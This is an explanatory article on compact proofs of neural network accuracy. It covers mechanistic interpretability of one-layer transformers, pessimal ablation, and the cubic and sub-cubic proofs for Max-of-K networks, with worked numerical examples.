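# Compact Proofs of Neural Network Accuracy and Their Relation to Heuristic Explanation

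## Reading a network's weights and proving facts about them

A compact proof of neural network accuracy is a short, checkable argument that a particular trained network gives the right answer on at least a stated share of its inputs. "Compact" means that checking the argument takes far less computation than running the network on every input. Researchers write such proofs using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by studying its internals. Related research seeks heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These give a best estimate of a network's behaviour, which later findings may revise. Both approaches come from AI safety research, where one ongoing worry is that a network may behave well on every test but badly in a situation nobody tested.

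### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. The network computes its output in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations, and they vary with the input.

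Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Their network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂. Each unit then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is the sum of the two results:

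output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The weights here are 1, 1, 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. For the input (0.5, 0.5) the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and the output is 1.

A network that chooses among several answers outputs a score, called a logit, for each one and predicts the answer with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so a proof that a prediction is right only needs to show that the correct answer's logit exceeds all the others.

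Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's prediction is right. It is defined only relative to a distribution, which specifies how often each input occurs. A network that errs on exactly one of a thousand possible inputs has 99.9% accuracy if all are equally likely, but 50% accuracy if that one input makes up half of what users send.

### A transformer with one layer

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name transformers as the main subject of mechanistic interpretability. Full-size transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which work on each token separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage,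 Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic left out the MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding them. They studied attention-only transformers instead, and the one-layer version is the simplest model in which tokens can affect one another.

Such a model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position that later parts of the network read and add to. An attention head then scores the current token against itself and every earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head averages information from those tokens, weighted by their shares, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one for each token in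 the vocabulary.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that multiplying out these steps turns the model into a sum of separate paths from input to output. The direct path skips attention, so the current token alone raises or lowers the logits, as when "Barack" makes "Obama" more likely. The other paths go through the attention head, which performs two separate operations. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines what share of the head's attention each token gets. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to, and so which logits go up. When the attention shares are held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, which makes them far easier to reason about than one would expect from the formula for a whole transformer.

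An example from Elhage and colleagues shows how much the weights can reveal. An attention head may raise the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and that of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no information about which token attended to "keep", so the head must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and that of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their models.

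Even so, they hesitated to call the one-layer model fully understood. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV circuit of a single head multiplies out to a table of about 2.5 billion entries. They compared their knowledge of the model to knowing what it means to query a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but the table is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, and a good explanation would have to compress it.

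### Why explanations are hard to grade

Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability by contrast with behavioural study, which treats the network as a black box and compares inputs with outputs. Mechanistic researchers examine weights and activations to characterise how the network computes its output. They usually produce a circuit, which here has a broader meaning than above and refers to a subset of the network's components and connections, with an account of what each part does. Researchers commonly test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with neutral values, such as zeros or averages, and checking whether the network still shows the behaviour.

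That test is weaker than it looks, because different explanations of the same network can pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. When they started instead with two candidate algorithms, they found perfect implementations of both in the network.

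Explanations of a network also depend on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. It ran the search for a circuit under thousands of combinations of settings, all drawn from published software, and turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a standardised statement about how the model works. The median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Some of this disagreement only reflects differences in circuit size. With size held fixed and removed from the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed, which is less than for random circuits but high for competent analysts studying the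 same model. It is unknown whether explanations of larger models would agree more.

Barez and colleagues also criticize researchers for hand-picking examples, omitting baselines, and rewarding explanations more for being persuasive than for being faithful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly lists among its questions how to validate an explanation without relying on the researcher's intuition.

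Proof is one possible way to grade an explanation of a network without the grade depending on who reads it. If the explanation omits something that matters, a guarantee built on it will be weak, however well the explanation reads. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes later studies that used the strength of the guarantee to measure the explanation's quality. Two rival explanations could still both support valid guarantees, so proof does not remove the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found.

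### Sampling, local verification and global proof

The ordinary way to learn a network's accuracy is random sampling: draw inputs from the distribution, run the network and count the right answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says how far to trust the count. If p is the true accuracy and p̂ the share of right answers among n independent draws, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

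With 10,000 random samples, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many samples. The margin doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, so sampling works as well for a huge model as for a tiny one, and it requires no understanding of how the model works.

The guarantee covers typical inputs but is of little use for rare ones. If all 10,000 answers are right, an error rate of 0.03% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence, and would mean 300,000 errors over a billion queries. The sample doesn't show which inputs would cause those errors, and the guarantee doesn't apply when someone deliberately searches for bad inputs or uses the network on a different distribution.

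Formal verification provides proofs instead of confidence levels, but so far it has mostly proved narrower claims. The standard one is local robustness, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines to mean that no input within a small distance ε of a given input gets a different classification. For an image, the claim might be that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the network's answer. Researchers in this area hold a yearly competition. A typical problem consists of a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, a value of ε and a time limit, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong result. A benchmark might contain a hundred such images, and certifying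 all of them would not establish what the network does on inputs farther than ε from every one of them.

Some tools do try to prove properties that hold for every input. Athavale and colleagues verify global robustness, the property that no small change to any input turns one confident classification into another. This is much harder than verifying local robustness, which concerns changes to a single given input, because the proof has to compare pairs of inputs. Local tools handle networks with thousands of units, earlier global tools managed tens at most, and theirs reaches about 500. A network can also be perfectly robust without being accurate, for example by giving the same answer to every input.

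*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of specific trained networks over their whole input distribution. The networks are one-layer attention-only transformers that identify the largest of a few numbers. Each bound accounts for every possible input and holds with certainty. For a very small network, such a bound can be proved by running every input, but this soon becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of only three tokens. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs at once, which requires a reason why they can be treated alike. Gross and colleagues observe that earlier verification methods tended to rely on the network's architecture alone for this reason. They instead used the algorithm that they had read out of the weights.

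Sampling still takes less work than a proof to estimate a network's accuracy on typical inputs, and the estimate is often closer to the true value. The advantages of a proof are its certainty and the understanding of the network that goes into it.

### Worst case and average case

The two-input network from above shows why that certainty is difficult to achieve. A worst-case claim covers every input, such as the claim that the output never exceeds 2. An average-case claim concerns the distribution of inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the output averages 7/6, the sum of the first hidden unit's average of 1 and the second's average of 1/6. Adding the units' maxima overstates the maximum output, because the first unit can reach 2 and the second can reach 1, but never on the same input. A verifier that doesn't account for this gets an upper bound of 3. The standard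 method that Athavale and colleagues illustrate with this network has this problem and gives a range of 0 to 3.

Accuracy is an average, so a theorem about accuracy is an average-case claim, but to prove it, the prover must assume the worst about whatever they don't understand. Suppose an answer counts as correct when the network's output is below 2.5, and that the network's true accuracy is therefore 100%. A prover who fully understands the first unit but knows only that the second lies between 0 and 1 must set the second to 1 on every input. The prover can then certify only the inputs for which x₁ + x₂ is below 1.5, which are 87.5% of the total. The theorem "accuracy is at least 87.5%" is true, but the bound is 12.5 points too low because the prover doesn't understand the second unit. Someone making an estimate could instead set that unit to its average of 1/6 and conclude that every answer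 is correct. That conclusion is right here, but the argument doesn't rule out that the second unit is large on exactly the inputs where that would push the output past the threshold.

### The people behind the first compact proofs

Jason Gross led the project and devised the proof strategies. Rajashree Agrawal helped steer it, contributed to its first experiment and developed the worst-case treatment of whatever an explanation leaves out. Lawrence Chan led the writing and turned informal claims into formal statements. Their co-authors were Thomas Kwa, Euan Ong, Chun Hei Yip, Alex Gibson and Soufiane Noubir. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, funded the work. Its founder, Paul Christiano, gave the project initial support and advised the team throughout.

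In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC welcomes the proofs as a starting point but rejects provable guarantees for large networks as an unworkable long-term goal. ARC wants to verify these networks with heuristic explanations, accepting a well-founded best estimate instead of the certainty a proof requires.

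## What a compact proof is

Every compact proof establishes a theorem of the same form. It concerns a trained network M, a distribution D over pairs of an input t and its correct label l, and a scoring function f that compares the network's output with the label. The theorem template of Gross and colleagues is

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D

The left side is the network's average score over the distribution, and b is a specific number, such as 0.67. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is the network's accuracy, and b is a lower bound on it.

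### A program and an argument

The proof has two parts. C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true average score, whatever weights C receives:

C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))] for every network M′

Running C on the weights of M gives b, and the full proof is Q together with the record of that run. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that his team wrote C in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and worked out Q with pen and paper. Both could also be written in a proof assistant, software that checks each logical step.

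The two-input network from the previous section is small enough to show how this works. Its output is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Suppose x₁ and x₂ each take one of the thousand values 0.001, 0.002, …, 1, and all million pairs are equally likely. The network is right when its output is at most 1.5. Running it on every pair shows it is right on 71.9% of them.

A program can use much less computation because the output never falls when x₁ or x₂ rises. (Raising x₂ may lower the second hidden unit, but it raises the first by at least as much.) The program divides the grid into 100 square blocks of 10,000 pairs each and runs the network only on the pair in each block where x₁ and x₂ are both largest. If the output there is at most 1.5, it is at most 1.5 throughout the block, and C counts all 10,000 pairs as right. Otherwise C counts them all as wrong. Since 67 blocks pass, b is 0.67.

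C cannot assume that fact, because Q has to hold for any weights. So C first checks that the first unit's weights are not negative and that, for both inputs, this unit raises the output at least as fast as the second can lower it. If the check fails, C returns 0, which is a valid lower bound for every network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives the program an interpretation of the network as an extra input and requires the bound to be valid even when the interpretation is false. Without that requirement, the interpretation could be a made-up accuracy figure that the program returns as its bound.

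The proofs by Gross and colleagues don't account for rounding. Q concerns exact real numbers, but computers round their results. A complete proof would also bound the effect of rounding and subtract that bound from b. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can do this, but they left it to future work.

### Length and tightness

The length of a proof is the computation needed to check it. Q is far shorter than the list of the network's weights, so Gross and colleagues ignore it and count only the computation needed to run C. They measure this either in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, or as a growth rate, which describes how the computation increases as the network and its inputs get larger. They accept any logical system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length.

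Running a network once takes roughly as many operations as it has weights, so running it on every input takes about the number of inputs times the number of weights. Gross told Filan that the target for a compact proof is closer to the sum of the two, which is what it takes just to read every weight and every input once. For a network with 100,000 weights and a million inputs, the product is 100 billion and the sum is 1.1 million. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets the same kind of target for a single MLP layer.

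Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. In the example it is 0.67/0.719, or 93%. When there were too many inputs to run the model on all of them, Gross and colleagues estimated the true accuracy by sampling. The tightness is then also an estimate, although b is still proved.

### The line that needs no understanding

The empty proof, in which C returns 0 without looking at the weights, takes almost no compute but gives a vacuous bound. In the brute-force proof, at the other extreme, C runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Q is trivial because C computes the accuracy by definition. The bound is 100% tight, but the proof takes an enormous amount of compute for any realistic set of inputs. Yip and colleagues call such exhaustive evaluation of an MLP layer a "null interpretation", since it requires no understanding of how the layer works.

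The prover can also run the network on only some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong. If all inputs are equally likely, checking half of them proves a lower bound on accuracy of at most 50%. If the prover first checks inputs that the network gets right, the bound rises in proportion to the compute used until it levels off at the true accuracy. Gross uses this relationship as the baseline for a proof that involves no understanding of the network.

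In the example, checking 100 single pairs proves an accuracy of only 0.01%, while the 100 block checks prove 67%. Reaching 67% along the line would take 670,000 runs. Cutting the grid into more or fewer blocks gives other proofs:

| Runs of the network | Accuracy proved with blocks | Tightness | Accuracy proved by checking single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 0.0004% |
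| 100 | 67% | 93% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 71.8% | 99.8% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 71.9% | 100% | 71.9% |

The proof falls below the line with one block, even though it uses a true fact about the network, but is far above the line with four. The 4-run proof is shorter than the 100-run proof but gives a looser bound, so neither is better on both length and tightness. Proofs that no other known proof beats on both measures form a Pareto frontier. Better understanding of the network should move this frontier towards shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

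The line is easy to beat, however. Many inputs share intermediate results, and a program that stores these instead of recomputing them can beat the line using only knowledge of the architecture. A proof above the line therefore uses some structure in the computation, but that structure may not come from training.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Explanations of a network usually leave out some of its parts. The usual way to test such an explanation is ablation, which replaces the omitted parts with neutral values, but this can overstate the network's accuracy. Suppose an explanation covers only the first hidden unit of the example network. The network would be right on 87.5% of pairs with the second unit set to zero, and on about 78% with it set to its average of 1/6. Both figures exceed the true accuracy of 71.9%, so neither is a valid lower bound.

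Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with the values that hurt performance most. As before, a prover who knows only that the second unit lies between 0 and 1 must set it to 1, which proves that accuracy is at least about 12.5%. If the prover also knows that the unit never exceeds x₁, the bound rises to about 50%. Both bounds are valid, but the second is higher because it uses more knowledge of the part that the explanation left out.

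When a network chooses among several answers, the prover can apply the same idea to its logits. Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. For each input, they find a lower bound on how far the correct logit exceeds every other logit in the idealised network, and an upper bound on how much smaller this margin could be in the real network. If the margin is at least 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the reduction could be as large as 6, the prover has to count the input as wrong, even though the network may well get it right.

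Pessimal ablation makes each check safe, but doing it separately for every input could take as much computation as brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore also relax the problem, replacing a large set of inputs with a small set of extreme cases, such as the corner pairs in the example. Q then has to prove that if the network passes the extreme cases, it is right on all the inputs they stand for. An extreme case doesn't have to be a possible input, because it can combine the worst behaviour of one part of the network with the worst behaviour of another, even if no input causes both.

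The difficulty is finding a relaxation that takes little compute but doesn't lower the provable accuracy too much. One option is to assume that an attention head puts all its attention on the worst token, since the head takes an average and an average is never worse than its worst element. Gross and colleagues point out that for a transformer that has to find the largest number in a list, this assumption proves an accuracy of 0%, because the head would then ignore the largest number. They needed a relaxation that accounted for how attention depends on the tokens.

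### Checking a proof and finding it

A proof's length doesn't include the work of finding it. Gross told Filan that he leaves out the time people spend studying the network and the work of finding any complicated data that the proof contains. Finding such data can take much more work than checking it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes several attempts, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. Gross and colleagues apply this rule to singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces. They count only the work of checking that the pieces have the right form and multiply back to the original matrix.

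The rule makes sense if length is meant to measure the quality of an explanation, because the time taken to find an explanation doesn't affect how good it is. The rule also suits automated interpretability. When an AI system labels a network's neurons, it is hard to know how far to trust the labels. Gross argues that if the system produced a proof instead, people could grade its understanding by the proof's length and tightness.

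A compact proof can therefore take far more effort overall than brute force. For the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers, brute force takes about a minute and a half, so a shorter proof isn't worth looking for if the only goal is to know the accuracy. Shorter proofs save work when there are too many inputs to run, or when researchers reuse C on many networks. They can reuse C because Q covers all weights, although the bound may be poor for a network that works differently.

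### Compressing the computation

Researchers often describe a good explanation as a form of compression. A compact proof compresses the computation of running the network on every input, rather than the network itself. Gross illustrated the difference with a network that always finds the largest of several numbers. "It computes max" is an extremely short description of that network, but it leaves out how the network finds the maximum, and it fits every other network that performs the task perfectly.

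*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three common measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The explanation "It computes max" would do well on all three, but it isn't a compact proof because someone still has to show that the model's particular weights compute the maximum. If that requires trying every input, the proof is as long as a brute-force proof.

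An explanation can also be larger than the network and still shorten the proof. Gross gives the example of rewriting a network to have a much wider hidden layer, with each input using only a small part of it. The rewritten network has more weights, but running it on a given input can take less computation.

### Other scores and other distributions

The template allows any score that has a formal definition. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* applies the template to loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and Yip and colleagues bound the error of an MLP layer. Gross and colleagues note that their programs already calculate the gaps between logits, so extending them from accuracy to a loss based on the probability of the correct answer takes little extra work. They also expect that upper bounds on performance would be straightforward to get, mostly by swapping minimums and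 maximums. A quality such as honesty is harder to fit, because it first needs a definition precise enough for a program to score.

Changing the distribution is often easy, because a proof typically divides the inputs into groups and bounds each separately. C then only has to weight the groups differently. In the example with 100 blocks, every block in which x₁ is at most 0.5 passes. If 90% of the inputs in actual use came from those blocks, the same runs would prove an accuracy of at least 90%, even if an adversary chose the inputs within each block. The same 100 runs would also prove 67% if x₁ and x₂ were uniform over all real numbers between 0 and 1, even though it would be impossible to list every input.

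However, the new bound may be weak if the proof's blocks are too large where most inputs fall under the new distribution. If x₁ always lay between 0.7 and 0.75 and x₂ were still uniform, the 100-block proof would give a bound of 0%, although the network would be right about 77% of the time. Using smaller blocks in that region would remove most of the difference but make the proof longer.

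## Proofs for a transformer that finds the largest number

The first compact proofs concern transformers trained on Max-of-K, the task of naming the largest of K numbers. Engineers have formally verified only a few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer. Gross and colleagues therefore chose the simplest setting in which they could ask whether a proof about a trained network can be shorter than a brute-force proof. They presented the study at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

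### The networks

Each network in the main experiment receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It is a one-layer attention-only transformer with a single attention head, a vocabulary of 64 tokens (one for each number) and a residual stream of width 32, for a total of 8,320 weights. The answer comes from the logits at the last position, so the last number in the list is the query token, from which the head attends to the list, and may also be the maximum. In the seminar slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross gives the example 40, 62, 3, 0. The network's logit is 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63, so it correctly answers 62.

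Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks with different random seeds. They trained each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, which took less than an hour on an ordinary processor. The networks average 99.92% accuracy over all possible lists. Lists of four numbers were the longest for which the team could feasibly test every possible list, so for these networks they could compare each proved bound with the exact accuracy. They also trained 604 networks on longer lists.

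### The algorithm in the weights

The team interpreted one network closely and then checked that the same description fits all 151. The networks attend mostly to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to.

Multiplying out the QK circuit gives a 64 × 64 table of attention scores, one for each pair of a query token and a token it might attend to. Singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of rank-one tables, each of which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row and has a singular value that measures its size. In these networks the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so one rank-one table accounts for nearly all the attention scores. Its column is almost constant, so the query token hardly affects where the head attends. Its row rises steadily with the size of the number attended to.

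On average, the score rises by 1.236 when the number increases by one. After the softmax, each number therefore gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the list 40, 62, 3, 0, practically all the attention goes to 62. Attention is more divided when the numbers are close together. In the list 61, 61, 61, 62, the maximum gets only about 53% of the attention, and the rest goes to the three copies of 61.

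The OV circuit gives another 64 × 64 table, which shows how attending to each number changes each logit. Attending to a number usually raises that number's own logit the most, by about 22 more than the average other logit. This fails for numbers below about 7, but those matter only when all four numbers in a list are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists. The direct path, which bypasses attention, contributes little. The order of the list also hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

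None of the proofs assumes that this description is true. It only guides the choice of which inputs to treat together.

### Choosing a budget first

Gross told Filan that he looked for proofs by fixing their length in advance. If the length may grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, C can treat every combination of three tokens, such as the query, the maximum and one other number, as a separate case, but if it may grow only with the square, C can do this only for pairs. He then went through the network part by part, asking how much of its variation he could capture within that length. He had to keep every possible maximum as a separate case, because the network's input format treats the 64 numbers as unrelated symbols, so that 62 is no more similar to 61 than to any other number.

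The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 lists. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 140 trillion. That looks too high, since evaluating the network's formula takes only about 2¹⁶ operations per list, or 2⁴⁰ in total. The shorter proofs need far fewer operations by either estimate, but the published saving may be too large by a factor of about a hundred.

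### The cubic proof

The cubic proof checks only "pure" lists, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the query and one other. A theorem in Q extends the result to all other lists. For example, in the list 10, 62, 30, 50, the maximum is 62 and the query is 50. Leaving aside some complications about position, the theorem implies that the network is right on this list if it is right on the pure lists 10, 62, 10, 50 and 30, 62, 30, 50.

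To see why, take any wrong answer, such as 61. Let wᵢ be *e* raised to the power of the attention score of the i-th number in the list. Let vᵢ be how far the wrong answer's logit would exceed the correct one's if the head attended only to that number, including the contribution of the direct path. The head takes an average weighted by attention, so the wrong answer's actual lead is

lead = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

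The network is right if this lead is negative for every wrong answer. The denominator is always positive, so the lead has the same sign as the numerator, which is a sum with one term for each number in the list.

Suppose the terms for 62 and 50 add up to −10, the term for 10 is +1 and the term for 30 is +4. The numerator is then −8 for the pure list with two 10s, −2 for the pure list with two 30s and −5 for the original list. The original list has one 10 and one 30 where each pure list has two of the same number, so its numerator is the average of the other two and can be positive only if at least one of them is. The same reasoning works with three free numbers, and it applies to each wrong answer separately.

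Gross and colleagues call this property convexity. It uses the attention weights that the network would compute for a pure list, unlike the cruder assumption that the head attends only to the worst token. In the slides *Compact Proofs* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues describe ranking the other numbers by a score that combines how much attention a number draws with how harmful that attention is. A number that is very harmful to attend to may therefore be safe if the head barely attends to it.

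The order of a list can slightly change the attention each number gets, so C assumes the least favourable order. It separately assumes the worst case for what the head copies from the positions themselves, as though all the attention went to the most harmful position. These assumptions lower the bound only a little because position has little effect in these networks.

C also has to count the lists each check covers. Suppose the maximum is 62, the query is 50, and two of the other three numbers are below 62. There are 3 × 62² = 11,532 such lists, and C covers them with 62 checks, one for each value that those two numbers could share. If the network fails the checks for 60 and 61, C counts as correct only the 3 × 60² = 10,800 lists in which neither of the two numbers is 60 or 61. It treats the other 732 as wrong, although the network may answer many of them correctly.

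C checks at most 64³ × 4 cases, or about a million. It multiplies out the tables for the three paths once and reuses them, so each case takes little more computation than one softmax. The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and establishes an accuracy of 95.3% on average over the 151 networks. Gross had given a preliminary figure of 98.4% in his seminar slides.

The remaining 4.6 percentage points are lists that the networks answer correctly but C cannot certify. Besides the losses from mixed lists and position, C loses some accuracy by choosing the most damaging wrong answer separately for different parts of the network. To save computation, it may add one wrong answer's lead from the direct path to a different wrong answer's lead from the attention head.

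This proof uses little of the interpretation. It relies on the division into paths, the importance of the maximum and the small effect of position, but not on the fact that larger numbers receive more attention.

### Treating small numbers together

A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of maximum, query and third number, so it has to cover many third numbers with a single check. It can do this because the model attends more to larger numbers.

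In the closely studied network, the correct logit usually leads every other by at least 7 when the head attends only to the maximum. Attending to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. A number that is 1 less than the maximum gets roughly a third of the maximum's attention, so it could contribute about 13 to a wrong answer, enough to overturn a lead of 7. The possible contribution falls to about 1.1 for a number 3 less than the maximum and about 0.3 for a number 4 less, so at a gap of 4 it hardly matters which number it is or what the head copies from it.

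C therefore sets a minimum gap between the maximum and the smaller numbers. If the gap is 4 and the maximum is 62, C treats all the numbers up to 58 as one case. It finds the number among them that would draw the most attention and the number that would do the most harm if attended to, and combines the two into an imaginary worst number. If the network's answer is right even with this number, it is right for every list with maximum 62 whose smaller numbers are all 58 or less. C counts the lists that contain 59, 60 or 61 as wrong.

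The gap can differ for each combination of maximum, query and count of smaller numbers. It is usually between 1 and 5, and relying on it excludes about 6.9% of lists in the closely studied network. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than running the network on every list, but C only has to read the gaps from a table and check that they work.

### The mean+diff trick

The direct path's contribution depends on the query and the wrong answer being considered, while the contribution of attending to the maximum depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. Adding the two for every combination of query, maximum and wrong answer would again take a number of steps that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A simple shortcut is to find the worst value of each contribution separately and add them. The resulting bound is valid but can be very pessimistic, because the two worst values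 may belong to different wrong answers.

A small example shows how much this can weaken the bound. Suppose there are two possible maxima, two possible queries and two wrong answers, A and B. The table shows how much each part of the network adds to the correct answer's lead over each wrong answer.

| Wrong answer | Head, first maximum | Head, second maximum | Direct path, first query | Direct path, second query | Direct path, average |
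|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 12 | −9 | −7 | −8 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The smallest lead that can occur is 3, for example 12 − 9 against answer A, so the network is always right. The shortcut adds the head's smallest entry, 3, to the direct path's smallest entry, −9, which gives −6, so the proof fails. The sum is too low because it combines a lead over B, the 3, with a lead over A, the −9.

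The mean+diff trick first adds the direct path's *average* to the head's contribution for the same wrong answer. This gives 5 and 4 for A and 5 and 6 for B, of which the smallest is 4. It then finds how far the direct path can fall below its average. The largest shortfall is 2, for B with the second query. The lead is therefore at least 4 − 2 = 2, and the proof succeeds without going through all the combinations. In general, for two functions f and g that share the variable y,

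min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)]

where ḡ(y) is the average of g over z. The inequality always holds, but it gives a good bound only when g varies little with z.

That condition holds in these networks, where the query has little influence. C averages both the direct path's contribution and the maximum's share of attention over the queries. The sub-cubic proof establishes an average accuracy of 70.2% with the trick and 34.9% without it. Both versions take about 2²¹ (2 million) operations, so the entire difference comes from using a fact about the networks that takes almost no computation to check.

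### Avoiding large matrix products

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies matrices to get the full 64 × 64 tables for attention, copying and the direct path. Multiplying a 64 × 32 matrix by a 32 × 64 matrix takes 131,072 multiplications. The low-rank proofs avoid the full product for attention, for the direct path or for both. They calculate the dominant simple pieces exactly and put a worst-case bound on the remainder.

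For attention, only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax shares unchanged. C therefore needs to bound the spread of the remainder within each row, meaning its largest entry minus its smallest. The max row-diff trick does this without computing the entries. If **a** is a row of numbers and B is a matrix, then

spread of **a**B ≤ |a₁| × (spread of B's first row) + |a₂| × (spread of B's second row) + …

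For example, let **a** be (2, −1) and let B have the rows (0, 3, 1) and (4, 5, 5). Their product is (−4, 1, −3), which has a spread of 5. The rows of B have spreads of 3 and 1, so the trick gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, a valid upper bound, though higher than the actual spread. The trick reduces the computation because it calculates the spreads of B's rows once and reuses them for every row of the other matrix. For the matrices above, this takes about 4,000 steps instead of 131,072 multiplications.

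With the trick, the low-rank proof for attention establishes an accuracy of at least 67.5% on average, only slightly less than the 70.2% from the full tables. With singular value decomposition alone, it establishes 28.4%. The trick makes a bigger difference for the direct path, where the low-rank proof establishes 63.3% with it but only 0.0003% without it, or about 57 of 16.8 million lists.

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. In the quadratic proofs, C applies the trick repeatedly along this product instead of multiplying out any of the matrices' remainders. Each application adds a worst-case allowance, and the proved accuracy falls to about 30%.

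### The bounds side by side

The table shows the main proofs for lists of four numbers. In the growth rates, v is the vocabulary size, k is the list length and d is the width of the residual stream. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Growth rate | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% ± 0.15 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% ± 0.9 |
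| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% ± 3.3 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% ± 8.0 |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 67.5% ± 3.5 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% ± 6.2 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 61.0% ± 6.0 |
| Quadratic attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% ± 3.7 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% ± 3.6 |

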